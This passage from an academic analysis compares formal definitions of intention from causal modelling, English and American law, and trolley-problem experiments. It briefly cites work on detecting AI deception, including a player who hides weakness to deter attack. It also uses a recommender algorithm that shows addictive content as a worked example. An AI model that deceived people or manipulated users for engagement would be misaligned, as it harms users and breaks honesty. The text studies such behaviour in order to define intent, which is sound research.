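If someone sticks to the default, then, we need another action to compare it with, and often no option stands out. The law sometimes provides one. Ashton allows the reference set to be anything from a single action to all of them, and notes that an omission can be enough for some crimes, typically when the accused has a duty of care towards a person in danger. Suppose a lifeguard stays in his chair while a swimmer drowns. If he values the swimmer's life at 2 and getting wet at −5, the rescue is worth −3 to him, but it would be worth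 2 if he could stay dry. If we compare staying in his chair with the rescue that his duty requires, he stayed there to keep dry.

### Can the modeller choose the verdict?

Choosing the reference set gives a modeller only limited control over what counts as intended. No choice of set would make the rescuer intend the deaths of Tom and Jim, because neither alternative becomes more attractive to him if they die. The same holds for any effect that meets the conditions of the earlier result on side effects and is no better for the agent than what each alternative would have brought. Within these limits, the objection is fair. An admirer of Daniel can leave out programme 2 and credit him with wanting to help the clinics, while a critic can include it and say he acted only for the schools.

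One reply is that intention is contrastive, meaning that people do one thing *rather than another* to achieve something. The job-seeker chose the first job over unemployment for the money and to impress his girlfriend, but he chose it over the second job only to impress her. Both statements are true, and they answer different questions. On this view the reference set is part of the question, so a modeller who silently changes it is answering a different question. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) makes the contrast explicit. In its example, a player who may be strong or weak wants an opponent not to attack. The opponent will attack if the player retreats, and the player hides any weakness. Relative to the honest policy of retreating when weak, the player intends the opponent not to attack, because the player would choose honesty if no attack were coming.

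The contrastive reply is convincing, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could not adopt it without giving up part of their argument. They consider it a problem that Daniel intends only the schools when the comparison includes programme 2. But the schools are why he chose programme 1 *rather than* programme 2, which would have given him an extra clinic. The result looks wrong only if one expects a single answer to what he intended.

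The contrastive reply also counts against reference sets with several members, because eliminating the larger sets hides some of the contrasts. For Daniel, the set {schools} from the comparison with programme 2 eliminates {schools, clinics} from the comparison with doing nothing. One could keep both results by reporting each comparison separately, but not by pooling them and dropping the contrasts. If the job-seeker could also have jumped into a river, which he would hate, pooling would imply that he took the job partly to avoid getting wet. Even when the comparisons are reported separately, someone still has to choose which contrasts are worth reporting.

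Another reply is that norms legitimately help to determine what people intend. This seems plausible in the rescuer's case, because when someone fails to do what he should, we ask what he was trying to avoid. But suppose he would lose an arm instead of his shoes by saving Tom and Jim, and keep the figure of −10.5. Few people think morality requires such a sacrifice, so the double rescue is no longer the moral choice that society expects. If the reference set then contains only doing nothing, the definition implies that he did not intend to keep his arm. But he clearly saved George rather than the other two in order to keep it, just as he did to keep his shoes in the original case.

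The norm affects which comparison interests us, but why he preferred one option to another depends on his own beliefs and preferences. The reply from norms is therefore best understood as advice about which options to compare. A stronger reading has the odd consequence that two people with the same beliefs and desires, facing the same choice, would have different intentions if their societies had different norms. This follows because the reference set is not part of the agent's epistemic state. So the 2018 definition reduces intention to beliefs and desires only once someone has chosen which actions to compare.

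### Norms, intention and responsibility

Intention is also supposed to help determine moral responsibility, so if moral norms help determine what someone intended, the reasoning may be circular.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own example is not circular, because each step depends only on the one before. The norm that one should save two people rather than one concerns the number of lives, so one can apply it without knowing what anybody intends. This norm puts the double rescue in the reference set. The definition then counts the clean shoes as intended, and this intention affects how responsible the man is.

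Using a norm to choose the reference set is circular if the norm itself refers to intention, as the doctrine of double effect does. Suppose there are several ways to stop a trolley, and the reference set for each consists of the other permissible ways. Whether one way is permissible depends on whether the agent would intend a harm by it. That depends on its reference set, and so on whether the other ways are permissible, which depends in turn on what the agent would intend by them. The definition does not guarantee that these conditions have exactly one solution. The simplest remedy is to choose the reference set without using any norm that refers to intention.

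Even without a circle, the same norm may count twice. We might blame the rescuer for leaving two people to die when he should have saved them, and then blame him further for intending to protect his shoes. But if that intention appears only because the norm put the double rescue in the reference set, it is not independent evidence against him. Someone who denies that he had a duty to save the two would also deny the intention, so the intention could not help to settle their disagreement. This problem does not arise if we state the contrast openly. Both sides can agree that he chose George over the other two for the sake of his shoes, and then argue about how bad that was. (The separate measure of blameworthiness compares an action with all the others, so it does not have this problem.)

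### Later definitions

Several later definitions keep the reference set or something like it, but do little to settle what belongs in it. Ward and colleagues describe it as a set of policies that the agent could have followed instead. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* has a set of "alternative decisions under consideration", which may mean the options that the agent himself considered. That reading would deal with the case of the man on the sofa, and would tie the comparison to the agent's state of mind instead of to other people's expectations. It would not give Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner the answer they want for Daniel, who certainly considered programme 2. It would also imply that a rescuer who never thought of saving Tom and Jim did not act to keep his shoes clean. That seems right, though one might blame him for not thinking of saving them.

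*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead defines an intention as a set of states that an agent is committed to reaching. With perfect information, a policy counts as having that intention only if, from every starting state, it makes reaching those states as probable as any policy could. A modeller can again restrict the comparison to a chosen set of policies. The effect is simpler than in the 2018 definition, because removing other policies can only make it easier for a policy to count as the best. A modeller could therefore attribute an intention to a policy by excluding every policy that is more likely to reach the intended states.

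The behavioural definition of Ward and colleagues has no reference set, because any change of policy counts. The modeller therefore does not choose the alternatives, but for an agent that always finds the best option, the definition amounts to comparing against every available action. Daniel would switch to programme 2 if the five schools were guaranteed anyway, and would stay with programme 1 if the four clinics were, so he again intends only the schools. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which restates the theory of Ward and colleagues, describes an intended outcome as the reason an agent chose its policy "over an alternative". Daniel chose programme 1 over doing nothing partly because of the clinics, but they were not a reason for choosing it over programme 2.

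## From affecting a variable to intending a particular result

In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a patient has malignant lung cancer, and his surgeon believes that only a dangerous operation to remove part of the lung could save him. The surgeon operates, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to operate, and the operation caused the death, but he did not intend the patient to die.

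That verdict does not follow from Definition 4.4, which picks out variables and not their values. Suppose that the operation has a 0.6 chance of curing the patient, who will otherwise die. A cure is worth 10 and the operation itself −1, so operating has an expected utility of 5 and not operating has 0. If the patient were going to survive anyway in exactly the settings where the operation would have cured him, not operating would have an expected utility of 6, more than operating. The surgeon therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but this does not yet show that he intends the patient to live.

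### Definition 4.8

An agent *intends to bring about* O = o by doing a, given an epistemic state and a reference set, if and only if three conditions hold:

(a) He intends to affect O by doing a.

(b) He thinks that a might result in O = o, meaning that a gives O that value in at least one causal setting with positive probability.

(c) Among the values that he thinks a might give O, none has a higher expected utility than o. For every such value o*,

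$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\,u\big(w(s, O \leftarrow o)\big) \ge \sum_s \Pr(s)\,u\big(w(s, O \leftarrow o^*)\big).$$

O can also be a set of variables, with o a combination of their values. For the surgeon, fixing the outcome as a cure gives a utility of 10 − 1 = 9 and fixing it as death gives −1, so he intends the cure and not the death.

The formula needs two small corrections. The full version prints the same value on both sides of the inequality, which would make clause (c) true of every result. The explanation below it and Ashton's restatement make the intended meaning clear. The formula also fixes O without fixing the action, so it could include worlds in which the surgeon never operates. Ward and colleagues calculate both sides with the agent's policy in place, which must be the intended reading, and the figures here do the same.

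When an agent is certain what his action will do, only one value passes clause (b), so there is no other value to compare it with under clause (c). The agent then intends whatever value the action gives to a variable he intends to affect, even an unwelcome one, such as the trolley hitting the man on the loop. Clause (c) can also handle unwelcome means under uncertainty, because setting a variable to a value also brings about that value's effects. Suppose the man on the loop has a 0.1 chance of jumping clear, in which case the trolley runs on and kills the five. The bystander still intends the trolley to hit him, because then one person dies instead of five.

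### Intentions that fail

None of the three clauses depends on what actually happens, so the surgeon intends to cure the patient even though the patient dies. Ashton points out that this fits a legal system that punishes failed attempts. It also suits an artificial agent that has to avoid certain intentions, since the agent must check its plans before it knows how they will turn out.

An agent can intend a result even when the attempt cannot succeed. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes a version of the plane bomber in which a law-enforcement agency has secretly sold him a dud. He thinks the bomb can explode, and Ashton concludes that his intention is the same as if it could. Definition 4.8 leads to the same conclusion, because clause (b) uses the agent's own probabilities.

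### Hoping and intending

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition captures much of the ordinary use of "intends" when an action's results are certain or nearly so. They observe that people often say "hopes" instead when the results are less certain. It seems strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize of $5,000,000. It also seems strange to say that a doctor intends to cure a cancer patient with an operation that he thinks has only a 30% chance of bringing complete remission.

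The legal examples count against requiring a minimum probability. Ashton describes an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he does hit his target, he surely intended to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), which is about methods that learn by trial and error without a model of their environment, cites the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account of intention. On Duff's account, an agent who intends a result wants it, believes that the act *might* bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The doctor with the 30% operation meets all three conditions.

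The oddity may come from the grammar. "He intends to cure her" is about the future and suggests a plan that the doctor expects to carry out, which is closer to what Bratman means by an intention. "He operated with the intention of curing her" sounds natural even if the chance of a cure is only 30%. Ward and colleagues set out to define this second notion, and Definition 4.4 also tests for it.

The requirement that an intended result be the best possible one is harder to defend. Ashton calls it "quite extreme" in some situations, since a good result may be good enough. Suppose an 80-cent ticket offers one chance in ten million of $5,000,000 and one in 20,000 of $10,000, and the buyer values money at face value. Each prize adds 50 cents to the ticket's expected value, so the ticket is worth 20 cents more than it costs. Clause (c) implies that she intends to win only the top prize, even though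 she would not have bought the ticket for that prize alone.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this difficulty. They write that once one thinks in terms of hopes, it may make sense to consider "all reasonably good outcomes", such as any prize over $10,000 or a remission of ten years, but they do not turn this into a formula. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* quotes a test that supports this suggestion, in which an agent intends those effects without which she would regard her action as a failure. The buyer would hardly think that buying her ticket had been a failure if it won her $10,000, so by this test she intends to win a large prize, whichever one it is.

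A modeller can get that answer from Definition 4.8 by replacing the amount won with a yes-or-no variable for winning a large prize, but must then decide what counts as large. One option is to count any result that would make the action worthwhile if it were certain. For the ticket, this would include every prize of 80 cents or more, which is a generous reading of "reasonably good".

Weighting results by their probability doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2015 account by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, as Ashton restates it, the agent's "best foreseen outcome" is the complete outcome with the highest product of utility and probability. In the bystander example, the lever has a 0.1 chance of being rusted solid, and each death counts as −1. If the bystander pulls the lever, the death of the one man scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and the death of the five scores 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5, so the death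 of the five is the "best" outcome. Adding 10 to every utility, which should make no difference, reverses the result.

### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues raise two objections to Definition 4.8. It can imply that an agent intends a result it cannot influence, and that an agent does not intend the result that explains its choice. They illustrate both with a new version of their recommender algorithm, in which the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm gets high utility when this happens, but nothing it recommends makes her more likely to fall asleep.

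They give no figures, so suppose that she falls asleep with probability 0.1, which is worth 5 to the algorithm, and that her watching while awake is worth 1. The algorithm shows her addictive content, which she always watches if she is awake. The reference set contains only the policy of always showing comedy, which she watches if she likes comedy. (The policy of matching her taste would be exactly as good as showing addictive content, and including it would bring back the problem with ties.)

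| State of the user | Probability | Addictive content | Always comedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| awake, likes comedy | 0.45 | watches: 1 | watches: 1 |
| awake, likes drama | 0.45 | watches: 1 | does not watch: 0 |
| asleep | 0.1 | app keeps running: 5 | app keeps running: 5 |
| expected utility | | 1.4 | 0.95 |

Let H be what the user does, with three values: she doesn't watch, she watches while awake, or she sleeps with the app running. If always showing comedy had the same effects on H as addictive content, it would also be worth 1.4. The definition therefore correctly implies that the algorithm intends to affect H. Under the addictive policy, H can take two values. Fixing it at "asleep" gives 5, and fixing it at "watches while awake" gives 1. Clause (c) therefore wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep and doesn't intend her to watch while awake.

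The objection depends on giving sleep its own value. As Ward and colleagues first describe the model, H has only two values, "watch" and "not watch", and a sleeping user counts as watching. With those values, sleep can't rank above watching under clause (c), and Definition 4.8 yields the harmless result that the algorithm intends her to watch. So the choice of values can change what counts as intended, just as the choice of variables can.

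Clause (a) treats sleep correctly, so the fault is in clause (c). Clause (a) gives the comedy policy the effects of addictive content one causal setting at a time. The user therefore sleeps only in the settings where she would have slept anyway, which adds nothing. Clause (c) instead makes each value certain and compares the results. In effect, it selects the outcome that would have the highest utility for the algorithm if it were simply given. The same mistake would count a woman who goes for a walk as having tried to bring out the sun, because she would prefer sunshine.

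Loosening clause (c) to accept all reasonably good outcomes would solve only half of this problem. It would let the algorithm intend the user to watch while awake, but the algorithm would still intend the user to fall asleep, because that is the best result and a looser clause can only add intended results.

### Raising the probability of a result

A simple repair would be to require that some alternative make the result less likely. Sleep has a probability of 0.1 under both policies, so this requirement excludes it. Watching while awake has a probability of 0.9 under the addictive policy and 0.45 under the comedy policy, so it meets the requirement and becomes the best remaining result.

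Ashton's legal definition of direct intent contains a similar condition, which he calls implicit aim. But he treats it as enough to show that the agent was aiming at a foreseeable result, which is too broad. A patient can die on the operating table only if someone operates, so not operating makes that death less likely, and every surgeon who knowingly takes the risk would count as aiming at it. The condition is safer as an addition to clause (c) than as a sufficient test of aim.

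Even so, it fails in another example from Ward and colleagues. A spy sends signals to enemy submarines to lead them into minefields, which may lie to the east or the west. Suppose the mines are in the east with probability 0.6, and a submarine that receives no signal picks a direction at random. Signalling then lowers the probability that a submarine goes west from 0.5 to 0.4. Yet when the mines are in the west and the spy sends a submarine there, he surely intends it to go west.

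Clause (c) also gives the wrong result for the spy. Fixing the direction as east leads the submarine to the mines with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 for west, so the clause implies that he intends only east. But he wants the submarine to go wherever the mines are, and no single direction describes that.

### Fixing outcomes in chosen settings

Ward and colleagues therefore drop the search for the best value. They keep the comparison in Definition 4.4, but they allow the effects of the chosen action to be fixed in some causal settings and not in others. For a single variable Z and a set W of causal settings, the value of an alternative a′ becomes

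$$G(a', Z, W) = \sum_{s \in W} \Pr(s)\,u\big(w(s, A \leftarrow a', Z \leftarrow z_s(a))\big) + \sum_{s \notin W} \Pr(s)\,u\big(w(s, A \leftarrow a')\big).$$

(The notation is adapted to match the earlier formulas. Ward and colleagues write about policies, which can depend on what the agent observes, and call this kind of fixing a *contextual intervention*.)

The definition then works as follows:

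1. Choose a set of variables that includes the one in question, and choose a set of causal settings for each variable.
2. Fix each variable at the value the chosen policy gives it, but only in the settings chosen for that variable.
3. Check whether some policy in the reference set is now at least as good as the chosen one.
4. Check that this would no longer be true if one removed any of the variables or any of the settings.

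If all this succeeds, the agent *intentionally causes* the value that the variable takes in each of its chosen settings. The definition thus picks out particular results without ranking them.

In the recommender example, fixing H where the user sleeps changes nothing, so minimality excludes those settings. Fixing it where she is awake and prefers drama raises the comedy policy's expected utility from 0.95 to 1.4, which is enough to satisfy the definition. The algorithm therefore intentionally causes drama fans to watch. Compared with always showing comedy, it does not intentionally cause comedy fans to watch, because they would have watched anyway. If the reference set also includes a policy of always showing drama, the algorithm intentionally causes comedy fans to watch too.

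The spy intentionally sends the submarine west when the mines are in the west and it would otherwise have gone east. The surgeon intentionally causes a cure in the settings where the operation works, and never intentionally causes a death. The repair also gives the right result for the lottery buyer, who intends to win whichever prize she wins. Her ticket is worth 20 cents, while the winnings from either prize alone, without a ticket, would be worth 50 cents, so each prize is enough for intention. In this case the repair does what Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wanted "reasonably good outcomes" to do, without requiring the modeller to choose a limit.

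Requiring the settings to be minimal has a drawback that Ward and colleagues do not discuss. Suppose the surgeon's patient has a common tumour with probability 0.5, a rare one with probability 0.1, and an incurable one with probability 0.4. The operation cures both the common and the rare tumour. A cure is worth 10 and the operation itself −2, so the expected value of operating is 4. If the patient were cured without surgery in the settings with the common tumour, the expected value of not operating would be 5, which is more than 4. If this happened only in the settings with the rare tumour, it would be 1. The only minimal set of settings therefore consists of those with the common tumour. If the patient turns out to have the rare tumour and the operation cures him, the definition implies that the surgeon did not intentionally cause the cure.

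That is wrong, since the operation worked as he meant it to. The definition treats success with the rare tumour as a welcome bonus, like Sibella's death when Louis ran a 20% risk of jail. The case also undermines Ward and colleagues' claim that an intended result can have any probability above zero, because the rare success doesn't count as intended when a more common one is already sufficient.

A less strict rule might avoid the problem. It would remove only the settings in which fixing the outcome does not improve the alternative, rather than every setting that the comparison does not need. This would still remove the settings with a sleeping user and those with an incurable tumour, but it would keep those with the rare tumour.

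### What the new definition guarantees

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent that intends to affect a variable, in the sense of Definition 4.4, intentionally causes at least one of that variable's outcomes. The proof starts by fixing the variables in a minimal set in every causal setting, then removes settings until all those left are necessary. At least one setting must remain for each variable, because otherwise that variable would have been unnecessary from the start.

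This argument works for single variables but not for pairs. Suppose a man carries a bag containing an umbrella and sunscreen on a day when it will either rain or be sunny. If neither staying dry nor avoiding sunburn would alone justify the weight of the bag, he may intend to affect both together. But the umbrella matters only in the rain and the sunscreen only in the sun, so he doesn't intentionally cause both in any one setting.

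Their other main theorem connects intention to *actual causation*, Halpern's account of when one event causes another. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. The idea is that if an alternative policy would have produced the same outcome in some setting, fixing the outcome there would make no difference, so minimality would remove that setting. The model has to be the agent's own because agents can be wrong about what their actions do. Ward and colleagues prove the theorem for models in which each variable has its own independent source of randomness.

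Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would have occurred whatever the agent did. This corollary answers the objection about the sleeping user, but it is slightly too strong. Suppose a woman presses a switch that lights a stove and starts an extractor fan. The fire is worth 10 to her, smoke in the room would be worth −20, and pressing the switch is worth −1. The room stays free of smoke either way, because the fan removes the smoke if she presses the switch and there is no fire if she doesn't. Pressing the switch therefore has a net value of 9.

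| Effects granted | What happens if she does not press the switch | Utility | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no fire, no smoke | 0 | no |
| fire | a fire with the fan off, so the room fills with smoke | −10 | no |
| absence of smoke | no fire, no smoke | 0 | no |
| both | a fire without smoke | 10 | yes |

The fire and the absence of smoke form a minimal set, so by the new definition she intentionally causes the room to be free of smoke, even though it would have been free of smoke anyway. The verdict is reasonable, because she wanted a fire without smoke and the fan kept the smoke out. It is also consistent with the theorem about actual causation, because Halpern's definition allows us to hold other facts fixed, and with the fire held fixed, the room would have filled with smoke if she had not pressed the switch. The corollary fails because it considers only what would have happened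 if she had acted differently, without holding any other facts fixed.

Ward and colleagues also prove a converse to their result about causal graphs. For any graph with a path from the decision through a variable to the agent's utility, there are equations and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes an outcome of that variable. The graph therefore shows which intentions are possible, but not which ones an agent has.

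### What the repair leaves unchanged

The comparison still relies on a reference set, so Daniel still intends only the schools when that set includes the other programme. The weak inequality remains, so ties still cause trouble. Minimality still produces the thresholds at which Sibella's death became a bonus and then stopped being one, and these thresholds now apply to causal settings as well. The results also depend on how the modeller divides events into variables, so the new definition does not settle whether Foot's explorers intended to kill the man they blew up. An agent still needs utilities for combinations of events it believes are impossible, such as an insurance payout without an explosion.

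*Towards Responsible AI* measures intention as a matter of degree. Its method uses a record of what an agent did to calculate an "intention quotient" and a measure of agency, which is roughly how much the agent's choices could have mattered. If agency is too low, or if the quotient falls between two thresholds, the method draws no conclusion and generates similar scenarios to gather more evidence. A recording of a sleeping user would presumably be inconclusive, so one would have to look at what the algorithm does when she is awake.

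## Foreseen harms in law and in people's judgments

The plane owner who plants a bomb for the insurance money knows that the explosion will kill his passengers. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he does not intend their deaths, but hardly anyone would accept that as a defence to murder. Judges have argued about such cases for decades, and psychologists have asked people about similar ones, so there is some evidence on how well the definition's treatment of side effects matches law and ordinary judgment.

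### The plane owner

The example comes from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. In Ashton's causal model of it, the explosion leads to both the payout and the deaths. The earlier figures were 100 for the payout and 1 for going shopping instead. If the deaths count as −50, an illustrative figure, planting the bomb is worth 50.

| Effects granted | What happens if he goes shopping | Utility | At least 50? |
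|---|---|---|---|
| none | the plane lands safely | 1 | no |
| bomb on the plane | explosion, payout and deaths | 51 | yes |
| explosion | payout and deaths | 51 | yes |
| payout | he gets the money and the plane lands safely | 101 | yes |
| deaths | the passengers die and he gets no money | −49 | no |

The bomb being on the plane, the explosion and the payout are each a minimal set, so he intends all three. The deaths are in no minimal set, so he doesn't intend them. This holds for any value he assigns to the deaths above −99, below which he would go shopping instead.

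This result depends on testing every strict subset. As shown earlier, the deaths would also be intended under Ashton's wording, which tests only the subsets that contain the variable in question.

Ashton's own calculation has a related gap. To show that the owner intends the bomb, the explosion and the payout, he adds the deaths and tests all four variables together. This set is not minimal on either wording, because the original three variables already raise the value of shopping to 51. Ashton treats it as minimal because it has only one extra member. He is still right that the owner intends the original three, since each passes the test alone.

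Ashton accepts the verdict on the deaths but thinks a theory of intention needs more, because otherwise anyone accused of a crime could claim they had a different aim.

### Direct and oblique intent in English law

Lawyers use *direct intent* for results that a person acts in order to bring about, even if the person doesn't want them for their own sake. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton cites a 1960 case about a man who bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition leads to the same conclusion, because if the mayor were going to take a bribe anyway, the man could expose the corruption and would have no reason to offer a bribe himself.

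*Oblique intent* covers results that a person foresees as virtually certain but does not aim at. In Ashton's example, a patient who goes to the dentist to have a rotten tooth pulled directly intends the extraction and obliquely intends the pain.

The leading case on oblique intent is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that Woollin had not wanted to do either. The trial judge told the jury they could find that he intended serious injury if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it, and they convicted him.

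The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, held that talk of a substantial risk had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. He said the jury should have heard the direction from an earlier case, *Nedrick*. Under that direction, jurors may not find the necessary intention unless they are sure that death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty (barring some unforeseen intervention)" as a result of what the defendant did, and that he realised this.

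Earlier judges had set the threshold lower. In *Hyam*, a case from the 1970s, a woman burned down her romantic rival's house, killing the rival's children. The House of Lords upheld her conviction for murder by three votes to two, but the three judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought it was enough that she had foreseen death or serious injury as highly probable, another that she had foreseen it as probable, and the third that she had realised there was a serious risk. Lord Steyn said the law was in "disarray" after *Hyam*.

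He accepted that the higher threshold may rule out a murder conviction in some cases. If a terrorist's bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team, the terrorist may well not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. But a jury can still convict him of manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence.

The direction matters only when the result was not the defendant's purpose. In Oxford University Press' *Guidance on answering questions in the book*, a companion to a criminal law textbook, Bob sets fire to Peter's house to terrify him, and Peter dies. The guidance concludes that Peter's death was probably not virtually certain, and that Bob therefore did not intend to kill him. The definition also implies that Bob did not intend to kill Peter, but it would imply this even if Bob had known that Peter could not escape.

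Lawyers disagree about whether foreseeing a virtual certainty *is* a form of intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn took the direction to mean that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". He also changed the word "infer" in it to "find", because several academics thought that "infer" made it less clear. (Both of Ashton's papers still quote it with "infer".) However, according to a summary by the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors, a later ruling held that *Woollin* had not laid down a substantive rule of law. The trial judge had told jurors that they could find intent proved if each defendant had appreciated that death was virtually certain. The appeal court held that this went too far, because such foresight was necessary for a finding of intention but not enough to settle the question.

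If foresight is only evidence, it is presumably evidence of purpose. Such evidence is useful when nobody knows what the defendant wanted, since a man who acts knowing that others will certainly die may well have wanted them to. But the plane owner example states what he wanted, so no evidence of his purpose is needed. Jurors who believe his story and still find that he intended to kill must be using a wider notion of intention than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.

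### Purpose and knowledge in the Model Penal Code

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that many American states have adopted at least in part, has separate words for the two notions. As Ashton quotes it, a person acts *purposely* with respect to a result if it is his "conscious object" to cause it. He acts *knowingly* if he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. Recklessness and negligence come below these. (Ashton's other paper introduces the wording for "knowingly" as the definition of acting purposely, but this is evidently a slip.)

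In these terms, the plane owner purposely destroyed the plane and knowingly killed the passengers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition can then serve as a definition of purpose, and its verdict that he did not intend the deaths no longer looks strange, because he could still have killed knowingly. The code also has a distinction like theirs between intending an action and intending an outcome, since a person's conscious object can be to engage in a kind of conduct or to cause a result.

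The conflict with law is therefore partly a disagreement over words. It has practical consequences if someone programs a machine, or instructs a jury, to treat all harms that are unintended under the definition as innocent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner come close to this when they write that the moral permissibility of an action "does not take into account unintended side-effects". Even the doctrine of double effect would not excuse the owner, since his insurance money does not outweigh the lives of his passengers. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate measure of blameworthiness, which does not depend on intention, he can still be blamed for the deaths.

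### Ashton's extension

Ashton proposes to add oblique intent to the 2018 definition. Suppose that an agent does a and thereby intends to bring about some result Ô = ô. Let O\* = o\* be a side effect, involving none of the variables he intends to affect, and let C be a level of confidence between 0 and 1. He obliquely intends the side effect if either its overall probability or its probability given success is above C:

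$$\Pr(O^* = o^* \mid A \leftarrow a) > C$$

or

$$\Pr(O^* = o^* \mid A \leftarrow a,\ \hat{O} = \hat{o}) > C.$$

Neither condition includes the agent's utilities, so oblique intent is easier to establish than direct intent, although one still needs to know that the agent intended something. If the owner's bomb is certain to explode, the deaths have probability 1, and the owner obliquely intends them whatever the value of C.

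The condition about success covers unreliable plans. In Ashton's example, a bomb has only a 1.5% chance of detonating, so the overall probability of the deaths is far below any plausible threshold. But the owner gets his payout only if the plane explodes, and if it explodes, everyone dies. Given the payout, the probability of the deaths is 1, so he still obliquely intends them. Without this condition, a bomber could avoid a finding of oblique intent by using a less reliable bomb. The Law Commission proposed similar wording, based on whether the defendant knew that the result would occur in the ordinary course of events if he succeeded in his purpose.

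The example works only if the owner still thinks the bomb is worth planting. If he values the deaths at −50, he doesn't, because a 1.5% chance of a net gain of 50 is worth 0.75 and shopping is worth 1. If he values them at only −20, planting the bomb has an expected utility of 0.015 × 80 = 1.2, and he goes ahead. The unreliable bomb therefore appeals only to an owner who cares less about his passengers, which makes it even odder to excuse him on the grounds that the bomb will probably fail.

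The condition about overall probability is needed for the opposite case, where the harm comes from failure. Suppose a man shoots at a pigeon sitting in front of his neighbour's window. He has a 2% chance of hitting the bird, and if he misses, the window breaks. Given success, the chance of a broken window is zero, but overall it is 98%. He surely can't excuse the damage by saying that the window would have survived if he had hit the bird.

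As written, though, the extension counts too many side effects as obliquely intended, because it requires a side effect to be probable but not that the agent could have made it less probable. Suppose a doctor gives painkillers, intending only to relieve pain, to a patient with incurable cancer who will die within a year whatever anyone does. The patient's death within the year has probability 1, so by Ashton's formula the doctor obliquely intends it. Ashton's verbal definition in the companion paper avoids this because it requires the action to *cause* the side effect, which the formula does not. One could restore something like this requirement by adding that some alternative action would have made the side effect less likely.

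This addition would also help with a harder case, which Ashton takes from the legal scholar J. C. Smith. A father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing that the fall will injure the child badly but that the child will die if they stay. Smith argued that a person whose purpose is to avoid a result cannot obliquely intend that result. Ashton's formula allows for this only by keeping the directly and obliquely intended variables separate. If survival and injury are different variables, the father directly intends the child to survive and obliquely intends the injury.

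With the added requirement, whether the father obliquely intends the harm depends on how we describe it. "Serious injury or death" would have happened whatever he did, so he does not obliquely intend it. But he could have avoided "broken bones" by leaving the child to suffocate, so he does obliquely intend those. Ashton notes that the law can excuse such a person through a separate defence of necessity, whether or not he intended the injury. That seems a better solution than looking for a set of variables under which he did not intend it.

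The extension also fails to cover some cases of direct intent that the 2018 definition misses. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb that may kill them, but there is only a 30% chance that Sibella will come to lunch. The 2018 definition implies that he does not intend her death. He does not obliquely intend it either, because its probability is only 0.3, both overall and if Rufus dies. A lawyer would still call this direct intent, because Louis wants her dead and direct intent has no minimum probability.

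Woollin's own case raises a further problem. Suppose he had known for certain that throwing his son would fracture the boy's skull, and had thrown him in a rage, against his own better judgment. Under the 2018 definition, he would have intended no result, because he did not think the throw was the best thing to do. Ashton's extension applies only to someone who already intends a result, so it would not apply to Woollin, although the direction in *Woollin* would. The simplest remedy would be to change the condition about overall probability so that it requires only a deliberate act, rather than an intended result.

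### What the 2015 experiments tested

Outside the law, the most direct evidence comes from the experiments that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues reported in 2015. They recruited 100 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to read versions of the basic trolley story, in which a man called Hank throws the switch. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. At least one track always held a single person, which gave 11 configurations.

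After each story, participants answered yes or no to three questions: whether it was morally permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he threw it "in order to kill" whoever was on the side track, and whether he threw it in order *not* to kill whoever was on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought Hank valued all lives equally or only those of his loved ones.

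In all 11 configurations, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save the people on the main track than that he acted to kill those on the side track. This agrees with the narrow view of side effects, since he was equally sure of both results. Participants were most inclined to say that he acted to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when the person he killed was his brother.

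The answers therefore varied in degree, while the definition of intention gives only a yes or a no. The degrees come from a separate part of the model, which represents an observer who does not know what Hank wants. The observer starts with a probability for each set of preferences Hank might have, sees him throw the switch, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The predicted strength of the "in order to kill" judgment is the updated probability that Hank had preferences under which he intended the deaths.

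In a simplified calculation with two of the published parameters, the observer starts with a 5% probability that Hank wants the people on the side track dead and a 55% probability that he values his brother far above strangers.

- If Hank kills one stranger to save five, almost anyone might have done the same, and the probability that he wanted the death stays at 5%.
- If he kills two strangers to save one, only a Hank who wanted them dead would have done it, and the probability rises to 100%.
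- If he kills two strangers to save his brother, a devoted brother would have done it too. The probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.55), or about 9%.

(The full model also has random noise and a chance that Hank wants as many deaths as possible, so its predictions are less extreme.)

Across all the questions, the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, and a version with three reached 0.95. To predict whether people would find the act permissible, the model gave a weight of 0.8 to the absence of an intention to harm and 0.2 to the balance of lives saved and lost.

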